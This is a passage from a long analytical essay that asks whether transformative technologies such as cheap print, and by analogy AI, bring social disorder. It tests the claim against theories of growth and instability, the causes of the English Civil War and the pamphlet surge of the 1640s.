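# Do transformative technologies bring social disorder? Early modern England, the early twentieth century and AI

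## The claim that new technology brings disorder, and how to test it

Some economists and historians argue that periods of deep technological change are also periods of political upheaval. Their usual examples are seventeenth-century England, where cheap printing spread in the decades around a civil war, and the early twentieth century, when electricity, engines and mass production came shortly before two world wars, communism and fascism. Progress in AI has revived the argument, and its best-known current advocate is Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University. The idea goes back at least to the 1960s, when Mancur Olson and Samuel Huntington argued that growth and modernisation could destabilise a country's politics. Most American officials at the time believed the opposite.

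### Cowen's two essays

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (March 2023), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he co-writes, Cowen argued that almost all living Americans have spent nearly their whole lives without truly radical technological change and under US dominance over much of the world, which kept them physically safe. He described them as living in a bubble "outside of history". He expected AI to bring radical technological change again, and thought that events in Ukraine and Taiwan might end US dominance. He expected the return of what he calls "moving" history to panic many people, disorient the rest and cause large changes in fortune, both good and bad.

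Cowen's main precedent is the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also carried the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He also lists the Wars of Religion and the bloodshed of the seventeenth century among the possible harms, though he calls it moot whether anyone can blame the press for such things. He would still take the press "in a heartbeat", and he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, so his essay argues against slowing AI down. But he also holds that nobody can foresee even the medium-term results of a radical technology. This fits poorly with the rest of the essay, because if it is right, we can learn little about AI from the history of printing, except that surprises are likely.

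The second essay, *Welcome to Our Weird and Wild Century*, appeared in The Free Press in April 2025. Cowen considers other descriptions of the present, including the end of the post-war order and a new Cold War with China, but prefers a comparison with seventeenth-century England. He describes that period in an excerpt published on Marginal Revolution. Belief that the world would soon end flourished, as did fear of witches. Protestantism splintered into sects, some of them extreme, such as the Fifth Monarchy Men, who expected a new reign of Christ. The Levellers, whom Cowen counts as the first libertarians, came out of the Civil War. Roger Williams took freedom of conscience to America, and Nicholas Barbon and Dudley North began to treat economics as a science. Cowen argues that the falling price of printing supported all of these developments. Gutenberg had built his press two centuries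 earlier, but in seventeenth-century England a commercial middle class could start to afford printed works.

The items on that list span nearly a century. King James published *Daemonologie*, his book on witches, in Edinburgh in 1597, and Parliament passed the harsher Witchcraft Act in 1604. The Levellers belong to the late 1640s, the decade of the surge in pamphlets, while Barbon and North wrote their main economic works around 1690. The surge came too late to explain the 1604 Act. A slow fall in prices over the whole century fits the dates better, but it does not explain why civil war came in 1642 rather than in 1620 or 1690. Several of the items, including freedom of conscience and the beginnings of economics, are new ideas rather than disorder, and a country can have many new ideas without violence.

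### What counts as technology, disorder and a link between them

The argument therefore needs clearer definitions. A transformative technology is one technology or a cluster of them that changes how most people work, communicate or fight. Social disorder means riots, political violence, revolution or civil war. War between states needs a separate count, because a government at peace with its own people can still invade a neighbour. Lists that combine the First World War with the Russian Revolution mix these two outcomes. A radical movement is an organised group that wants to replace the basic political, religious or economic order. It need not be violent, so the Fifth Monarchy Men qualify whether or not they took up arms.

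A technology could lead to disorder through at least four channels. In the information channel, cheaper communication spreads ideas, fear and organisation, as when printed pamphlets carried accusations of witchcraft from town to town. In the displacement channel, people lose their livelihoods. In 1830, for example, English farm labourers smashed the threshing machines that had taken their winter work. In the state-strain channel, economic change outpaces a government's revenue, institutions or legitimacy. Jack Goldstone's *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* explains the English and French revolutions in roughly this way, but the pressure in his account comes from population growth, so states can break down without new technology. In the violence channel, new weapons, transport or organisation make violence easier to commit or larger in scale, as dynamite did for the bomb-throwers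 of the late nineteenth century.

The same invention can also work against disorder. Railways helped strikers gather but also carried the troops sent to disperse them, and a government can print pamphlets as easily as its enemies can. The net effect has to be worked out case by case.

### Olson and Huntington on growth and instability

Olson (1963), in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, disputed the view of officials and scholars who had called economic development a key to peace and a "bulwark against international communism". He argued that fast growth is destabilizing because it moves people between classes. Some lose their trade and standing, while others get rich but find that the old elite still keeps rank and office to itself. Both groups have lost their ties to families, guilds, castes and villages, and Olson thought them more likely than settled people to join a revolt. Growth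 also draws people into cities, where agitation is easier and new ideas spread faster.

He went further and argued that rapid growth can make many people, even most, poorer for a time. A 2006 essay of the same title in The American Interest sets out his reasoning. Investment reduces current consumption, and prices tend to rise faster than wages during inflation. The gains may also go to a few people. If five households earn 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, their average and median incomes are both 10. If growth changes those incomes to 7, 8, 9, 12 and 24, the average rises by a fifth to 12, but the median falls to 9 and three of the five households are poorer.

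Olson's cases included interwar Czechoslovakia, Cuba before Castro and Russia under the last tsar. Some of his evidence was poor. He treated the rise of the Communist vote in Czechoslovakia during the 1950s as a sign of discontent, when, as The American Interest points out, the regime controlled the elections. But he also wrote that it would be absurd to explain instability by growth alone. In a footnote, he said he expected the thesis to fit poor countries with rigid, traditional institutions much better than rich ones, and to fit the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand least of all, because their institutions had developed amid constant change. Anyone who applies Olson's thesis to AI in America has to address that limit, and also whether growth will be fast enough, since Cowen told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that AI would add only about half a percentage point a year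 to growth.

Huntington (1968), in *Political Order in Changing Societies*, borrowed most of his list of growth's destabilising effects from Olson but emphasised political institutions. He argued that cities, schools, literacy and mass media make people want more and bring them into politics faster than parties, courts and civil services develop. When new groups find no working institution to take up their demands, the result is riots, coups and insurgencies. Traditional and modern societies can therefore both be calm, but the transition between them is dangerous: "modernity breeds stability, but modernization breeds instability." Among countries where between 25 and 60 per cent of people could read, 22 out of 23 were unstable, compared with 5 out of 23 where literacy was above 90 per cent and 3 out of 6 where it was below 10 per cent. With only six countries in the least literate group,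 the evidence that traditional societies are calm is much thinner than the evidence that modern ones are.

Huntington summarised the process in three ratios:

- social mobilisation ÷ economic development = social frustration
- social frustration ÷ mobility opportunities = political participation
- political participation ÷ political institutionalisation = political instability

Social mobilisation here means the spread of literacy, schooling, city life and media. Mobility opportunities are the chances a person has to get ahead by moving or changing occupation, and institutionalisation is the strength and adaptability of parties, legislatures and the like. Substituting each line into the next gives

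instability = social mobilisation ÷ (economic development × mobility opportunities × institutionalisation).

These quantities have no common units, so the formula shows only the direction of each effect. Economic development is in the denominator, so growth makes politics more stable in this scheme, whereas for Olson rapid growth destabilises it. Technology affects both the numerator and the denominator. Cheap print or radio raises mobilisation. A machine that makes food and cloth cheaper raises development, and one that closes off a trade reduces the opportunities open to the people who practised it.

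### The case that growth calms politics

The officials whom Olson attacked had reasonable grounds for their view. A government can give one group more without taking from another when total output is rising, but not when it is standing still. Growth may also occupy ambitious people who might otherwise have gone into what Huntington called "coup-making".

Huntington acknowledged evidence for this view, printing a table that compared economic growth with deaths from domestic political violence in 53 countries between 1950 and 1962. None of the seven countries where income per head grew by 6 per cent a year or more had as many as 10 deaths per million people, while five of the six with growth below 1 per cent had at least that many. West Germany and Japan were among the countries that grew very fast with little or no violence. Across all 53 countries, the correlation between growth and violence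 was −0.43, a moderate tendency for faster-growing countries to be less violent.

Much of that tendency comes from mixing rich countries with poor ones. Rich countries in those years grew faster and were also more peaceful, for reasons that may have had little to do with each other. Among the 34 countries with incomes below $500 a head, there was almost no correlation (−0.07). Violence also frightens investors and wrecks factories, so it may have caused the slow growth. Huntington's figures refute the claim that fast growth generally brings bloodshed, but they do not show that growth prevents it. Data on education supported his argument better. Across 70 countries, the rate of change in primary-school enrolment had a correlation of 0.61 with political instability.

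Later history gave Huntington's argument mixed support. In his 2006 foreword to Huntington's book, Francis Fukuyama thought that the worst instability had occurred in countries at an early stage of modernisation or in the middle of an economic setback, and gave the Iranian revolution of 1978 as the most notable example of mobilisation outpacing institutions. He also found the general calm after 1968 surprising, and the Soviet collapse hard to reconcile with Huntington's argument. The American Interest attributes the calm of post-war Japan and West Germany to clear and accepted rules, which the Allies had largely imposed. That explanation is closer to Huntington's than to Olson's, because it depends more on institutions than on the pace of growth.

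### Four tests for any case

It is easy to write a story in which a new machine brings down a government, so we should test any such story on timing, place, channel and comparison.

The test of timing is whether the change came before the disorder. William Caxton set up the first press in England in 1476 and the Civil War began in 1642, but a delay of 166 years could connect almost any invention to almost any war. Cowen shortens the gap by looking at the price of print instead of its invention, which is sensible, but he then has to show when the price fell. Disorder can also cause the change. Under England's licensing rules, printers needed official approval before they could issue a text. A political crisis makes people want more news and leaves the censors without power, so a surge in pamphlets may be an early result of the breakdown it is supposed to have caused.

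Researchers can test the claim by checking whether disorder was worse where there was more of the technology. If threshing machines caused the riots of 1830, parishes with machines should have rioted more often than parishes without them. Comparing places within one country keeps the king, the war and the national harvest roughly the same for everyone. But farmers bought machines where grain was the main crop, and labourers in those districts may have been restless anyway. Researchers therefore look for a natural experiment, a comparison in which something close to chance decided who was exposed to a change. For example, a hill might block a radio signal to one village but not to the next. In other cases they use an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only through the suspected cause, such as a feature of the land that made a machine more useful but gave nobody a separate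 reason to riot.

The test of channel requires direct evidence of how the technology led to unrest, in what rioters attacked, what they demanded and what they had read or heard. Unrest caused by new information should follow the spread of print or radio, even among people whose jobs were safe, while unrest caused by displacement should follow lost work, even among people who could not read. Large towns have more printers and more unemployed people than villages do, so a correlation between towns and riots does not show which channel was responsible.

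Comparison takes in the places and periods where a technology spread and no disorder followed. The cases belong in a table with four cells, in which each letter stands for a number still to be counted:

| | Disorder | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Fast technological change | a | b |
| Slow technological change | c | d |

The claim that fast change makes disorder more likely means that the rate of disorder in periods of fast change, a ÷ (a + b), is higher than the rate in periods of slow change, c ÷ (c + d). England in the 1640s, Russia in 1917 and Germany in 1933 all go into cell a, as would almost any other case that a supporter of the claim is likely to bring up. No number of cases in that cell can settle the matter, because the same list of upheavals is compatible with very different rates. Suppose a historian finds 12 upheavals in times of fast change, and 10 upheavals and 30 quiet periods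 in times of slow change. If 36 periods of fast change passed quietly, the rate of disorder is 25 per cent in both rows and technology made no difference. If only 4 passed quietly, the rate is 75 per cent under fast change and 25 per cent under slow change.

The other cells are easy to fill from Huntington's own material, at least if economic growth stands in for technological change. West Germany and Japan go in cell b. Bolivia, Argentina, Honduras and Indonesia, which had many deaths from political violence in the 1950s and low or even negative growth, go in c. Ethiopia, Liberia and Saudi Arabia, traditional societies where internal war was rare, are candidates for d.

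In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how much the omission can distort a study's conclusions. She retested the arguments of three highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and each time the conclusion differed from the original.

One reasonable reply is that a single catastrophic case can matter more than fifty calm ones, and that studying it closely may reveal a mechanism that no correlation would. The American Interest compares political collapse to the crashes of the Comet 1, the first passenger jet. Most of its flights were safe, but that was no comfort to the people on the flights that crashed. This is a good reason to study the English Civil War in detail, but it doesn't show that new technology usually brings such wars. That is a claim about frequency, and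 testing it requires the calm cases too.

Hindsight can also bias how periods are sorted into the table's rows. Nearly every half-century since 1500 contains some invention that later looked transformative, so a writer who already knows how the periods ended will tend to put every one that had a revolution in the top row. It is safer to choose a direct measure of technological change, such as the price of a pamphlet or the number of machines in a county, and to set the line between fast and slow before looking at the riots.

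## Why the English monarchy broke down in 1637–1642

Seventeenth-century England is Cowen's main comparison for the present, so the civil war that began there in 1642 is the first case to test.

### From personal rule to civil war

Charles I ruled England, Scotland and Ireland as three kingdoms with separate institutions. In England he had no standing army and few salaried officials, so he relied on landowners to run the counties and on Parliament to vote taxes. In 1629 he dismissed Parliament after quarrels over religion and taxes he had collected without its consent, and he governed without it for eleven years. He raised money by selling monopolies on goods such as soap, and in 1635 he extended ship money to inland counties. Coastal counties had traditionally paid this levy in times of naval danger. Meanwhile William Laud, the archbishop of Canterbury, brought back ritual and strengthened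 the authority of bishops. Puritans, the Protestants who wanted further reform of the Church of England, feared that Laud and the king were leading it back towards Catholicism.

The breakdown started in Scotland in 1637, when Charles tried to impose an English-style prayer book on the Scots, most of whom were Presbyterians. They rebelled, and he lost two short wars against them in 1639 and 1640. To pay for the fighting he called a Parliament in the spring of 1640, but its members wanted to discuss their grievances first and he dissolved it after three weeks. Scottish troops then occupied the north of England, and in November he had to call another Parliament, known as the Long Parliament.

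During 1641 the new Parliament dismantled the king's personal rule. It had his chief minister, the Earl of Strafford, executed. It abolished ship money and Star Chamber, a royal court that punished the government's critics, and it passed laws that required a parliament every three years and forbade the king to dissolve this one without its consent. Many members would have been content to stop there. In October, however, Catholics in Ireland rose in revolt, and stories of massacre spread through England. Putting down the revolt required an army, and many members did not trust Charles to command it. In November the House of Commons passed the Grand Remonstrance, a long list of complaints against his government, by only eleven votes. In January 1642 Charles came to the Commons with soldiers to arrest five of its leading members, who had already escaped. He left London soon afterwards, and in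 August he raised his standard at Nottingham and the war began. Parliament won, and in 1649 it put him on trial and beheaded him.

The wars killed about 190,000 people in England, according to a lecture published by the John Hampden Society. About 84,000 of them died in combat, almost half of those in skirmishes and other minor fights. The total was a little under 4 per cent of England's roughly five million people. The same share today would be more than two million.

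### How fast England was changing

If technology caused this, England should have been changing quickly before 1640. The most thorough recent estimate comes from the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?* Nobody measured English output at the time, so they worked from two things that old records show fairly well, real wages and population. While the amount of land is fixed, each extra worker has less of it to work with, and wages fall. In logarithms, the simplest version of their model is

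w = φ + a − αl

where w is the real wage, l the number of workers, a productivity and φ a constant. The slope α measures how sharply wages fall as workers multiply. The Black Death killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to the economy, so they used it as a natural experiment. Comparing wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s gave a value for α of 0.70, which means that 1 per cent more workers lowers wages by about 0.7 per cent. Once α is known, any change in wages that population cannot account for is a change in productivity.

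Plague halved the population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose. The population then recovered between 1450 and 1600, and wages fell. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity had hardly changed in more than three centuries. Later in the seventeenth century wages and population began to rise together, which required productivity growth. The table gives the average rates of that growth from the simple model and from a fuller one, which adds capital and reduces the importance of land once steam engines began burning coal.

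| Productivity growth per decade | Simple model | Fuller model |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1600 | 0% | 0% |
| From 1600 to the early 1800s | 4% | 2% |
| From 1810 | 19% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the fuller model, in which productivity grew by about 0.2 per cent a year from 1600. At that rate it takes some 350 years to double. Income per head in rich countries has grown about ten times as fast since the Second World War, at roughly 2 per cent a year, although income and productivity are not quite the same measure. Cowen expected AI to add half a percentage point a year to growth, and that addition alone is more than twice the English rate. Productivity rose by about 8 per cent in total over the four decades before the Long Parliament met, or by 13 or 14 per cent on the simple model.

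The date when growth began is also uncertain. All versions of the model favour 1600, but the simple one gives only a 60 per cent chance that growth began before 1640, by which time the monarchy was already in trouble. Two earlier estimates show no burst of growth just before the war. Gregory Clark's series implies that English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Stephen Broadberry's team found slow but steady growth in income per head from 1270 onwards.

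Some things changed fast. London grew from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670, and the share of workers in farming began a long decline around 1600. England and Wales used about twelve times as much energy from coal in 1700 as in 1560. London in 1640 was very different from the city of two generations earlier, but the economy as a whole was growing too slowly for most people to notice.

### The rising gentry and its critics

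Even slow growth can shift wealth from one group to another, and for much of the twentieth century historians looked for the cause of the war in such a shift. In the 1530s Henry VIII had seized the estates of the monasteries, and the Crown later sold much of this land. Prices then rose for a century, which hurt noble families who lived on fixed rents. R. H. Tawney argued in 1941 that these nobles were "living like rich beggars" while the gentry, the landowners below them in rank, bought up estates and farmed them for the market. In his view, political power had not shifted along with wealth, and the war corrected this. Lawrence Stone also blamed the nobles' extravagance, and later argued that they had lost land and prestige just when the king needed their protection. Christopher Hill, a Marxist, described the war in 1940 as the overthrow of a feudal order by a capitalist one.

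Hugh Trevor-Roper reversed Tawney's argument. He attacked Stone's statistics and argued that the rebels were "mere gentry", country landowners who had no office at court and were getting poorer. As Roberts recounts in *The English Revolution in Historiographical Perspective*, Hill and Perez Zagorin replied that Trevor-Roper had few figures of his own and had never made clear who the mere gentry were. J. H. Hexter accused both Tawney and Trevor-Roper of economic determinism. He thought the nobles had declined because the Tudor kings had replaced their private armies with a national one.

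The social accounts fit poorly with the evidence of who fought on which side. A review of Austin Woolrych's *Britain in Revolution* in The New York Review of Books concludes that the Marxists never showed that the war followed class lines. Nobles and gentry still ran the country after the monarchy returned in 1660, and capitalism grew faster later in the century for reasons largely unrelated to the war. London's civic leaders leaned towards the king in 1640, contrary to what Hill's account would predict, and Puritans in Parliament had to engineer their removal.

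A newer study, the political scientist Dasgupta's *The Commercial Origins of Democracy* (2024), gives Tawney some support. Dasgupta built an index of commercial farming for English counties from the value of their former monastic land, their distance from London and the size of their commercial class, which he estimated from more than 50,000 wills. A county one standard deviation higher on the index was about 17 percentage points more likely to elect an opponent of the Crown to the Long Parliament. In his model, landowners who sell to the market pay royal taxes that others escape, and each joins a rebellion only if enough others seem likely to join. A slow spread of commerce can therefore produce a sudden revolt once it passes a threshold.

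Dasgupta acknowledges that he cannot isolate cause and effect. Counties near London also had easier access to the capital's news and preachers, so the index may reflect access to information. He also treats the 1640 elections as a referendum on the king, although few voters that November can have expected a war, and many MPs chose their side only in 1641 or 1642.

### Members of Parliament with shares overseas

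Saumitra Jha, a political economist at Stanford, collected evidence on individual members instead of counties. Joint-stock companies, which first appeared in England in 1552, allowed a country gentleman who knew nothing about trade to buy part of a voyage or a colony. These shares gave him a quarrel with the king that he did not have as a landowner, because the common law protected property in England fairly well, but the king controlled customs duties, war and colonial charters. He could raise the duties on the East India Company's goods, and in 1624 the Crown revoked the Virginia Company's charter. Customs duties rose from 5.2 per cent of Crown revenue in 1552 to 52.5 per cent on the eve of the war, Jha told Kinni (2015) in *Saumitra Jha*, an interview for Stanford's business school. If the conflict was about control of overseas trade, owners of overseas shares should have turned against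 the king, while owners of domestic shares should have been no different from anyone else.

Jha (2015), in *Financial Asset Holdings and Political Attitudes*, tested this on 528 members of the Long Parliament. He compared investors with members who were similar in inherited wealth, ties to the court and whether their fathers were merchants, and he controlled for the number of Puritan ministers in their counties. Overseas investors were 16 to 23 percentage points more likely to side with Parliament, depending on the controls. Domestic shares had no clear effect. In 1642 overseas investors were also 21 to 25 points more likely to subscribe to a loan for defending London against the king. They were somewhat more likely than other members to have held royal office before 1640, which does not fit Trevor-Roper's picture of rebels shut out of the court.

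Men who enjoy risk may be drawn to both shares and rebellion, so Jha (2008) used an instrumental variable in *Shares, Coalition Formation and Political Development*, an earlier version of the work. Francis Drake came home from his voyage around the world in 1580 and raided Spanish ports a few years later, which set off a fashion for overseas ventures. Members who came of age soon after these exploits were more likely to buy shares than those who grew up later, when most of the companies had disappointed their investors. Jha found that members who invested for this reason were around 60 per cent more likely to support Parliament than similar members who held no shares. The design is clever, but these men had also come of age during Elizabeth I's long war with Spain, and they may have disliked Charles's peace with the Spanish whether or not they owned shares.

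In the 2008 data about a fifth of members, or roughly 110 of the 528, held overseas shares. If shareholding made each of them 20 percentage points more likely to oppose the king, it moved about 22 members from one side to the other. That is only 4 per cent of the House, but the Grand Remonstrance passed by eleven votes. Jha also told Kinni that four of the five members Charles tried to arrest would have been royalists without their shares. An average effect of 20 points is too small to support such a claim about particular men.

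Most investors had not made money from their ventures, so these results do not show that new commercial wealth brought down the king. About three-quarters of the shareholders in Jha's 2008 data had invested in unprofitable companies, and probate records show no rise in the wealth of English businessmen until the trade boom of the 1660s. Jha's investors mostly wanted a foreign policy that might make them rich. Traders were not taking over Parliament either. Fresh's *Elite Persistence in the Era of England's Expanding Overseas Trade* finds that only a modest share of its members from about 1550 to 1750 represented commerce.

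### Population, prices and a poor Crown

Goldstone's theory, which traces the strain on the state to population growth, explains why the gentry debate was so hard to settle. In a farming society whose institutions cannot easily adjust, population growth raises food prices and lowers wages. Landowners who can raise their rents make large profits. *English Secular Cycles* (Alexander, 2016) describes how others, tied to long leases, fall behind and may have to sell. Some of the gentry were therefore rising, as Tawney thought, while others were sinking, as Trevor-Roper thought, and both groups competed for a limited number of offices and honours. The Crown also suffered, because its costs rose with prices while much of its income did not.

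Goldstone first turned these pressures into an index in 1986, to explain the English case. It has three components, which Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress*, call mass mobilisation potential, elite mobilisation potential and state fiscal distress. The first measures how ready ordinary people are to join a revolt, the second how fiercely the upper classes compete for positions, and the third how far the state is from paying its way. In the usual form the index multiplies them:

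political stress = mass mobilisation × elite mobilisation × fiscal distress

If all three components double, stress rises eightfold. If one stays close to zero, stress stays low however bad the others become, so a solvent government can survive a hungry population. Peter Turchin has since applied the theory to modern societies.

Goldstone reports that the index accounts for the outbreak of the English Revolution, and several of its inputs point to these decades. Measured in silver, wheat cost about six times as much at its peak in the 1640s as it had a century earlier. Dasgupta calls this hyperinflation, but it averages less than 2 per cent a year. Other inputs fit less well. Real wages had stopped falling by about 1600 and recovered a little over the following century, so ordinary people's living standards were not at their worst when the war began. Wheat prices reached a similar peak in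 the 1690s without a civil war. The index allows for that, since its other two components may have been low by then, but this flexibility makes the theory harder to refute. Some of the inputs have no direct records and, as Stachowiak and Pasek acknowledge, require "modelling, extrapolation or an educated guess".

Goldstone's theory seems to conflict with Jha's evidence on crown finances. Goldstone describes a state running out of money, while Jha describes a king whose customs revenue was making him steadily more independent of Parliament. Both can be right, because Charles could pay for his government in peacetime, and did so for eleven years, but could not pay for a war. Once the Scots had an army in the field, he needed taxes that only Parliament could approve.

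The theory's greatest strength is that it also applies to other countries. Goldstone's *East and West in the 17th century* compares the English crisis with the rebellions in Ottoman Anatolia, which began in the 1590s, and the riots in Ottoman cities. The Ottoman disorder culminated in the killing of a sultan in 1648, a few months before Charles was executed. The Ottomans had no joint-stock companies, and no press printed books in Turkish until the 1720s. A large monarchy could evidently break down in the 1640s without the technologies on Cowen's list.

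In *Global Crisis* (2013), the historian Geoffrey Parker offers another explanation for why crises struck so many places at once. He argues that unusually cold and erratic weather ruined harvests across much of the world, and that rulers made matters worse by continuing to fight expensive wars. Catalonia and Portugal revolted against the king of Spain in 1640, the Ming dynasty fell in China in 1644, and rebellions broke out in Naples, France and Ukraine later in the decade. Parker does not think the weather alone was enough. Japan went through the same cold years under the Tokugawa shoguns, but its state did not collapse, and he credits its government for much of this.

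Bad weather explains the popular revolts in Parker's book better than it explains the split in the English ruling class. According to the John Hampden Society lecture, ten harvests failed between 1645 and 1660, all after the war had started. Hunger may have made those years more radical, but the MPs who quarrelled with Charles in 1641 were landowners arguing about religion, law and the command of an army.

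### Three kingdoms and a run of bad decisions

In the 1970s historians known as revisionists stopped looking for deep causes. Conrad Russell, the most influential of them, thought England in 1637 was "a country in working order". Its parliaments had quarrelled with the king but contained no organised opposition, and most members wanted to agree with him. Russell thought the monarchy broke down because Charles ruled three kingdoms with different religions and tried to make one of them conform. The Scottish revolt forced him to call Parliament, and the Irish revolt forced him and Parliament to decide who would control an army. When fighting began, people in more than half the English counties tried to arrange local pacts of neutrality.

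Woolrych gave a similar account. He argued that the laws of 1641 could have been the basis of a lasting settlement, as they were in 1660, when Charles II took the throne. In 1642 they failed because plots and rumours of plots had destroyed trust on both sides. He also put much of the blame on Charles I, who was stubborn, unreliable and a poor judge of what was politically possible. Since 2007 historians have debated the role of a small group of noblemen who deliberately undermined the king's authority.

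The New York Review of Books objects that the revisionists played down real divisions. Members of Parliament raised many of the same complaints in 1640 as in the late 1620s, so the conflict did not begin with the Scottish prayer book. Professions of loyalty are also weak evidence of harmony, because Parliament's supporters insisted well into the war that they were fighting the king's evil advisers, not the king.

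The revisionists explain better than anyone why the crisis came when it did, but they have more trouble explaining why it was so severe. Elizabeth I fought Spain from 1585 until her death in 1603 and kept her throne, whereas two short campaigns against the Scots left Charles at Parliament's mercy. The difference was partly due to money and partly to years of distrust, and Goldstone's theory explains at least the money. Neither account depends on a new technology, and the two are compatible, since Goldstone's explains why the monarchy was fragile and the revisionists' explains why it broke in 1640 rather than in 1620 or 1660.

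### How much technology can explain

Technology still had some influence, mostly indirect. Ocean-going ships and better charts opened the trade that supplied the king's customs revenue and attracted Jha's investors. Ships also brought the American silver that helped push up prices, but population growth, largely a recovery from plague, drove up food prices as well. The joint-stock company was a financial innovation that affected a few thousand investors, so it hardly changed how most people worked.

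The displacement channel explains little here. Landlords drove peasants off the land by enclosing fields, but they did so without machines, and the most brutal evictions took place in the fifteenth and early sixteenth centuries. The violence channel is more plausible, because new weapons and larger armies had made war more expensive for every European ruler. Historians call this change the military revolution, but they date its beginning anywhere from 1494 to the campaigns of Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden after 1618. That range is too wide to usefully test whether the timing fits. The military revolution may help to explain why Charles could not afford a war, but it does not explain his decision to start one over a prayer book.

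Bouscasse and colleagues see some support for the Marxist view in the fact that growth probably came before the revolution. The timing fits, but an 8 per cent rise in productivity over forty years is unlikely to have been the main cause of a civil war. Their measure is also a residual that includes trade and changes in institutions as well as technology. England had one of the most dramatic political collapses even though its economic change was modest by the standards of this period or any later one.

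The remaining possible cause is print. The surge of pamphlets came in 1641, after the Scottish revolt, the two lost wars and the elections to the Long Parliament, so it could not have caused any of them. It could, however, have spread the rumours that made a settlement impossible in the winter before the war.

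## Cheap print and radical movements in England, 1640–1660

English printers issued more titles in 1642 than in any other year before the eighteenth century. Most were pamphlets, single-sheet broadsides and weekly newsbooks that sold for about a penny or a few pence. During the civil war and the eleven years without a king that followed, movements formed to extend the vote to more people, farm the land in common or prepare for Christ's rule on earth. If cheaper communication ever brings disorder, this period should be one of the clearest examples.

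### How large the surge was

The figures come from several catalogues, which differ slightly in what they include. *The Blazing World* (Healey 2023) gives the number of surviving titles up to 1641. *The end of censorship* (Clegg 2009) repeats the historian David Cressy's figures from the English Short Title Catalogue, which covers Britain and North America up to 1800. Cressy also counted the items from each year in the collection of George Thomason, a London bookseller. Thomason tried to buy everything that came out and collected about 24,000 pamphlets, newspapers and manuscripts, according to *Collecting Revolution* (Peacey 2024).

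| Year | Surviving titles (Healey) | English Short Title Catalogue | Thomason's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1630s, per year | just over 600 | | |
| 1640 | 848 | | |
| 1641 | 2,042 | 2,177 | 721 |
| 1642 | | 4,188 | 2,134 |

The two totals for 1641 differ by less than 7 per cent, so it is reasonable to join the series. Together they show the number of titles rising about sevenfold between the 1630s and 1642. Thomason's collection is a less reliable measure. Christopher Hill's essay *The printing explosion 1640–1660* contrasts Thomason's 22 purchases in 1640 with more than 2,000 in 1642, but Thomason had only just begun collecting in 1640. He acquired a third of the catalogue's titles for 1641 and half of those for 1642, so his purchases grew faster than the output of the presses.

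Thomason's collecting may have inflated the other counts too. People threw pamphlets away, and some titles survive only because he kept them, according to Rutgers University Libraries' *Pamphlet Wars*. Nobody collected on that scale in the 1630s, so part of the apparent rise is probably due to better survival. Survival cannot explain most of the rise, because people at the time immediately complained about the flood of pamphlets.

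Printing had been in England since 1476. Keay (2022), in *The Restless Republic*, puts output at just over fifty books in 1500, 300 in 1600 and more than 2,300 in 1648. The printers of the 1640s used the same kind of hand press as their grandfathers, but the market had changed. In the 1620s anyone who wanted to read speeches from Parliament or satires on the king's ministers usually had to pay for a handwritten copy or borrow one from a friend. By 1641 much the same material was on sale for pennies. Cowen is therefore right that political reading became cheaper, but this was because printers had begun to publish what scribes used to copy, not because the presses had improved.

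### Control of the press and its failure in 1641

The Crown controlled printing with the help of the Stationers' Company, the guild of London printers and booksellers, which received its charter from Queen Mary in 1557. Robertson, in *Censorship and Conflict in Seventeenth-Century England*, describes the charter as a bargain in which the Stationers got a monopoly in exchange for helping to stop seditious books. Barnard, in his *Introduction* to a volume of the Cambridge history of the book, regards it more as an ordinary step for a guild, although both sides soon saw how to use it. The charter confined printing to London, apart from some rights of the two universities, and allowed the Company to search for illegal books anywhere in the country.

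The licensers who approved texts were mostly clergymen working for the archbishop of Canterbury or the bishop of London. Star Chamber and High Commission, the leading church court, punished offenders. In 1637 a Star Chamber decree tightened the rules and limited the number of master printers to twenty. *De facto freedom, de facto authority* (Mendle, 1995) treats this decree as the high point of royal control.

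Censorship was much looser in practice than the rules required. Barnard calls it "ad hoc, inconsistent, opportunistic and usually ineffective", and reports that some Company officials seized illegal books and then sold them. People still read forbidden pamphlets, and the thesis *Illicit Printing in Early Modern England* argues that these led the public to see politics as a fight against conspirators. If that is right, print had been adding to distrust of Charles's government for years before the surge.

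The system broke down in the spring of 1641. With Charles dependent on Parliament and Laud in prison, neither officials nor Stationers were confident enough to enforce the old rules. In March the Company complained to the House of Lords about unlicensed books. The bookseller Richard Whitaker said he had found at least a hundred pamphlets in Henry Walker's house, and searchers found copies of a recent Scottish declaration at the printer John Beale's house. Parliament did not abolish Star Chamber and High Commission until July. *Dating Civil War Pamphlets, 1641–1644* (2014) dates the loss of effective control from that summer, but Mendle's evidence shows control was already failing in March.

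Parliament wanted the king's powers over the press for itself, and in June 1643 it passed an ordinance that restored licensing with the Stationers' help. John Milton attacked the ordinance in *Areopagitica* (1644) and thought it hardly different from the decree of 1637. The ordinance was enforced, and a raid in February 1644 seems to have ended Gregory Dexter's London career. *Print, Censorship, and Ideological Escalation in the English Civil War* (Como, 2012) identifies Dexter as a printer for both Milton and Roger Williams, the champion of free conscience on Cowen's list. The republic passed a stricter printing act in 1649, and in 1655 Oliver Cromwell, by then Lord Protector, closed all but the official newsbooks. The press was almost uncontrolled for about two years and patchily controlled for seventeen, although Hill writes of twenty years of free talk and publication.

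### Did the end of licensing cause the surge?

Most historians have thought so. Fredrick Siebert, whom Clegg quotes, wrote that printers were free for the first time to print "what they pleased". The book-trade historians D. F. McKenzie and Sheila Lambert challenged this explanation.

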